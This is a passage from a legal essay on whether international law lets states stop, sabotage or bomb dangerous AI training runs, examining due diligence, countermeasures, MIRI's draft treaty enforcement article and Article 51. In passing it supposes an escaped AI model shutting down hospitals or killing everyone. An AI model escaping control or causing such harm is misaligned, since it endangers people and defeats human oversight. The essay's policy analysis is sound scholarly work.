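A state that breaches its duty must stop the breach and repair any injury it has caused, and it may have to guarantee that it will not repeat the breach. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* lists the same consequences for breaching the climate duties. To stop its breach, the unregulated company's government would have to regulate the company, and perhaps halt the training run until somebody had assessed the risk. The training itself would not become illegal, because the Commission says that a government's failure to take care does not make a lawful activity prohibited.

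An international court could order these things, and could order a pause while it heard the case, but only if both states consented to its jurisdiction. China has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United States withdrew its acceptance during the Nicaragua case. Under the 2001 articles, either state can demand an impartial fact-finding commission if the two have failed for six months to agree on another way to settle the dispute, but some training runs would be over by then.

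The injured state could also take countermeasures. For example, if it had promised in a trade agreement to supply advanced chips, it could suspend deliveries until the other government assessed the training run. (If it had never promised the chips, it could refuse to sell them without needing a legal excuse.) A countermeasure must respond to a real breach, aim to make the other state comply and be proportionate to the injury. It should be reversible as far as possible, and the injured state should normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. A state that takes a countermeasure when there was no breach has itself broken the law.

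This matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction because a failure of due diligence might justify some cyber operations to slow down a training run. Corn and Jensen thought countermeasures against China's AI research were hard to justify because in most cases the research broke no rule, but a failure of due diligence could break one. Secret sabotage would still fit the rules on countermeasures badly, because a government that wants to hide its role is unlikely to make a formal demand first, and because corrupting a model could be irreversible.

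Countermeasures may never involve force, and *Corfu Channel* shows that the Court can be strict even about lesser forms of self-help. Three weeks after mines killed British sailors in the channel, the British navy swept it without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had failed in its own duty. Without a right of self-defence, bombing a data centre that had not yet caused any harm would be much harder to justify than the minesweeping.

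Identifying who may complain about a breach is easier than identifying the victim of an attack. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the Court held that states owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole. If duties over AI were owed in the same way, any state could demand that a reckless government comply, without proving that the model would strike its own territory first. It is unsettled whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures.

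### If compensation comes too late

Compensation suits harm like that in *Trail Smelter*, where the tribunal could put a price on damaged timber and Canada could pay it. If a model kills millions of people, no government could pay for the damage, and if it kills everyone, no one will be left to compensate. A state that believes a model could do this may feel that the law gives it a claim for damages instead of protecting its survival.

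The Commission made a similar point in 2001, saying that compensation often cannot restore what existed before an accident. That is why its articles are about prevention. A government should assess a training run and warn other states before the run begins, and those states can object if the government does not.

The reply is sound for these procedural duties. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along a Nicaraguan river without first assessing the road's effects, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The reply is weaker for the duty of prevention itself, because under the Commission's rules on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. Before a disaster, other states could therefore complain much more easily that a government had skipped an assessment than that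 it had completed one and then made a terrible decision.

A government could still assess the risk honestly, notify everyone, listen to their objections and go ahead. The law accepts this outcome for most hazardous activities, because the state has reduced the risk as far as it reasonably can and the benefits may justify the remaining risk. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a training run that still had a ten per cent chance of killing everyone. A government that authorised such a run could hardly claim to have taken "all appropriate measures", since it could have refused permission.

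## Could a treaty or new state practice make training count as an attack?

States made the rules on the use of force and can change them. If current law allows a government to carry out a training run that might kill everyone, other governments could sign a treaty allowing them to stop it. They could also start to read Article 51 more broadly, so that such a run counts as an armed attack or the start of one. A draft of such a treaty already exists, but the broader reading is so far only a prediction.

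### What the draft agreement allows

The draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025.

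Article XII deals with enforcement. It starts from the right of self-defence in Article 51 and lets any party take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware. It sets these conditions:

- The party has credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to.
- The action is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Unless time is short, the party first tries measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.
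- The party does not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime.
- It publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.
- It stops once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended.

Much of this resembles the ordinary law of self-defence, but "imminently" here refers to the training, not to an attack. Intention hardly matters, because Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Article XII could therefore cover all four cases, including the peaceful programme and the unregulated company, if their training runs were large enough.

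It also applies to states that never joined the agreement or that leave it. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Under Article XV, other states could still take Protective Actions against it afterwards.

In paragraph 8 of Article XII, the parties agree that a Protective Action that meets the conditions is neither an act of aggression nor a justification for using force. They also promise not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. If one party bombed another's data centre under those conditions, the second party would already have agreed not to retaliate.

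The draft treaty doesn't require anyone to approve a strike beforehand. An Executive Council reviews it afterwards, but the council would at first consist only of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country could probably block a finding that its own strike had been unjustified. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a better safeguard because its council has 15 members and decides most matters by majority.

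Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They state it because they think deterrence is central to the plan and works better when everyone knows the consequences of cheating. Stating the threat also lets them include limits on its abuse. In the companion version, the drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law" and want experts to review the text. Article XII is therefore best read as a draft, but better wording would not solve its main problems.

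The drafters' precedents are legally weak. They cite the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet worm, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and Operation Desert Fox, a four-day American and British bombing campaign against Iraq in 1998. These show that governments sometimes act against weapons programmes. But the Security Council imposed the sanctions, no government officially claimed Stuxnet, and the United States and Britain justified Desert Fox by citing earlier Council resolutions. For states that withdraw, the drafters cite the sanctions on North Korea, which the Council also imposed and which did not involve force.

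### Can a state agree in advance to be bombed?

When a state invites foreign forces onto its territory, its consent takes their operation outside the ban on force altogether, as Corten explains in *Intervention by Invitation*. If a government lost control of a company's data centre and asked a neighbour to bomb it, the neighbour could lawfully do so. Article XII depends on a much more doubtful kind of consent, given years in advance by a government that will probably oppose the strike when it comes.

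The Institute of International Law's *Military assistance on request* (2011), a resolution by an association of leading scholars, requires a state to make a separate request in each specific case, even where a treaty provides for military assistance. The state may also withdraw its consent at any time, regardless of the treaty's terms. The resolution does not bind states, and it covers only help against private groups during unrest that falls short of civil war. If the same rule applied to Article XII, though, a government that decided to build superintelligence could withdraw its consent even after the bombers had taken off.

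A fair objection is that this makes the promise worthless, because states sign treaties to limit their own later choices. A government might sincerely want to stop its successors from joining an AI race. Two existing treaties show how far states have been willing to bind themselves in this way.

The first is the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the Union's Assembly decides to. The text on the African Court's website also bans members from using force against each other or interfering in one another's affairs. Supporters argue that these bans don't contradict the right to intervene, because each state consented to intervention when it joined.

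But Amvane (2015), in *Intervention pursuant to article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act*, points out that Article 4(h) does not settle whether the Union must first get the Security Council's authorisation. Article 53 of the Charter requires that authorisation before a regional organisation takes enforcement action. In practice, the Union has been cautious. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to seek an intervention under Article 4(h) if the government refused to admit the force. Burundi refused, and African leaders abandoned the deployment the following month.

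Article 4(h) is also easier to defend than Article XII. It requires African leaders to decide together, while Article XII would let any single party to the AI agreement act on its own judgment. Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* raises the possibility that Article 4(h) might be reconciled with the ban on force because the ban on atrocities is itself peremptory, meaning that states may never depart from it. Whether that argument succeeds is uncertain, and it isn't available for Article XII because no peremptory rule forbids training a large AI model.

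Cyprus is a less encouraging example. When the island became independent, it signed the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960) with Greece, Turkey and Britain. Under Article IV, the guarantors must consult one another if somebody breaks the treaty. If they cannot act together, each "reserves the right to take action" with the sole aim of restoring the arrangements the treaty created.

In July 1974, officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the Cypriot president, and Turkey invaded five days later. In *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, Kareklas calls Article IV the strongest basis of Turkey's case, but the article does not mention force, so lawyers still dispute whether "action" includes an invasion. The Security Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention. Turkey went on to occupy more than a third of the island, and its troops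 are still there.

Article XII avoids some of these faults. It names military action openly, forbids permanent occupation and requires a public statement of when the operation will end. But the Cyprus treaty also limited Turkey to a single aim, and Turkish troops stayed in Cyprus. The clearer wording also has a legal disadvantage. A court could uphold the Cyprus treaty by reading "action" to mean peaceful action, but it could hardly read a clause about destroying AI hardware that way.

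### States that never joined

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted them. This rule appears in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties but is much older than the convention. The United States and China could agree to sell no AI chips to other countries, since no state has a general right to buy them, but their agreement could not take away another country's legal protection against force.

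Paragraph 8 would still have some effect. Suppose a party bombed a data centre in a country outside the agreement. That country could still call the strike an armed attack and defend itself, but any ally that had joined the agreement would have promised not to treat the strike as aggression. If that ally also had a defence pact with the victim, it would have made conflicting promises.

Unlike a state that never joined, a state that withdraws might still have to surrender its chips, because the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to provide that some duties continue after a state leaves. But the Institute's objection could be raised against treating the former party as still consenting to being bombed, and the objection would be much stronger if the state had left because it no longer accepted Article XII.

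This is a serious weakness because the treaty has to cover every country to work. Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence anywhere would endanger all states, and they expect American and Chinese pressure to bring nearly every country in. If they are right, the few countries left outside would probably include the ones most determined to build superintelligence, and the treaty gives no legal basis for attacking them.

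### Article 103 and the rules no treaty can change

Article 103 of the Charter makes a member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other agreement, so a government could not excuse an unlawful air strike by citing a later treaty.

Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory rule when states conclude it, and the ban on aggression is the standard example of such a rule. Some lawyers have used this argument against the Cyprus treaty, as a legal text published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs acknowledges. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States similarly said that the Soviet-Afghan friendship treaty was void if it really authorised the invasion.

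The Vienna Convention also does not let states remove a clause that conflicts with a peremptory rule and keep the rest of the treaty. If Article XII conflicted with such a rule, the whole agreement could be void, including the limits on training and the inspections. Governments that wanted to keep those parts would take a large risk by adding permission to bomb states outside the agreement.

Article XII invokes Article 51, so it could be read as permitting only what the Charter already permits. Courts usually prefer a reading that keeps a treaty valid, so they might accept this one. But Article XII would then add no right to use force against a state that has not consented, and the parties' agreement not to call an act aggression cannot change whether it is.

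Even without Article XII, a treaty could make large training runs unlawful, which would allow countermeasures against a party that carried one out. It could station inspectors in data centres and let them cut the power, which is much easier to consent to than an air strike. The parties could also promise to take serious breaches to the Security Council, which can authorise force against states inside or outside the treaty.

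### How the reading of Article 51 could change

States can amend the Charter, but two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify the amendment. More often, states change how they apply the existing words. For example, the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for the Council's substantive decisions, but for decades the Council has passed resolutions when one of them abstained. The International Court of Justice accepted that practice in 1971.

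Customary law changes in a similar way, when states adopt a new practice in the belief that the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The Court said in 1969 that a new rule can form in a short time if the practice is extensive and virtually uniform and includes the states whose interests are specially affected. In the Nicaragua case, it said that a state's reliance on a new exception to the ban on intervention might help change the law if other states shared its view in principle.

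For a strike on an AI data centre to help create a new rule, the government responsible would have to tell the Security Council that the training itself was an armed attack, or made one imminent, and other governments would have to accept that reasoning. The specially affected states would include the United States and China, which would have to accept that the rule also applied to their own data centres. If many governments protested, that would suggest the strike broke existing law rather than helped create a new right to use force.

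Secret sabotage would do almost nothing to change the law, because a state that corrupts a rival's training run and denies it has not claimed a right that others could accept or reject. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction therefore have to choose, since deniable sabotage may slow a rival down but only open action with a legal justification could help change the law.

Even open justifications can be hard to interpret. Corten notes that governments mix legal, political and moral arguments, and that lawyers have to work out which parts express a view of the law. For example, the states that attacked Iran relied on many grounds at once.

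### What changed after 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the usual example of rapid change in the law of self-defence. Until then, many lawyers had thought an armed attack had to come from a state or from people acting on its behalf. Al-Qaeda, a private group, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The next day, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in a resolution condemning the attacks, and NATO invoked its mutual defence clause for the first time. On 7 October the United States and Britain began bombing Afghanistan, whose Taliban government had sheltered al-Qaeda. They told the Council that they were acting in self-defence, and few governments objected.

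If states could accept self-defence against a private group in less than a month, they might move just as quickly after a disaster caused by AI. But even that change is not fully settled. The Taliban's support for al-Qaeda linked the case to a state, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice still tied self-defence to attacks by states. Corten reports that legal writers remain deeply divided, and about 300 people signed a 2016 text objecting to the abusive use of self-defence against terrorism.

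The change was also narrower than the one AI would require. In 2001 states reconsidered who could carry out an armed attack, but nobody doubted that an attack had taken place. To cover training, they would have to give up the requirement that an attack has happened or is about to happen. The Bush administration tried to loosen that requirement in 2002 and largely failed. In 2005, world leaders declared at the UN that the Charter's existing provisions were enough to deal with the full range of threats.

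A disaster caused by AI might therefore change the law on some points but not others. If an escaped model shut down hospitals in several countries, governments might quickly accept that a private company's model can carry out an armed attack, or that an armed attack can be unintentional. They might also accept force against another model that was already escaping. Accepting force against every large training run would be a further step.

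### Will norms adapt?

Hendrycks and Khoja predict that norms will "adapt to strategic realities", and that governments will then have little difficulty justifying sabotage to other countries or to their own public.

This is plausible as a political forecast. Other states might tolerate a frightened government's strike on a data centre, as they tolerated Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007, but that tolerance did not create a right to bomb reactors. The comparison with mutual assured destruction also weakens the legal case. That policy threatened only retaliation, so it could become normal without any change to Article 51, whereas sabotage before any attack would require one.

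Under present law, a state may not use force in self-defence just because it fears for its survival. Dill (2023), in *Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law*, finds that the threat must amount to an armed attack. Once a state has the right to use force, the law largely lets it decide what it is fighting for, how much force is proportionate to that aim and when to stop. If Dill is right, the armed-attack requirement is one of the few firm limits on a defensive war, which is a good reason to be careful about loosening it.

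A wider rule would also apply to every state, so an American government that wanted it for strikes on China would give China the same right. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lose hope of sabotaging their rivals or stealing their models. The wider rule could make it lawful for them to start such a war.

Supporters can answer that states already have the means to sabotage one another, so a clear rule might at least make their behaviour more predictable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, and says they would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it. That ability to stop the other side may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other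 sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks and become dangerously unstable. A legal right to strike would then encourage each side to fire first.

The draft agreement deals with this better than a change in custom would. Its parties would all accept the same limit on training, and a government that kept to it and let inspectors confirm this would have less to fear from the others. Under custom there would be no numerical limit and no inspectors, and each government would decide for itself which of its rivals' models were too dangerous to finish. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General advised against giving states a right to take preventive military action without the Security Council's approval, warning that "allowing one to so act is to allow all".
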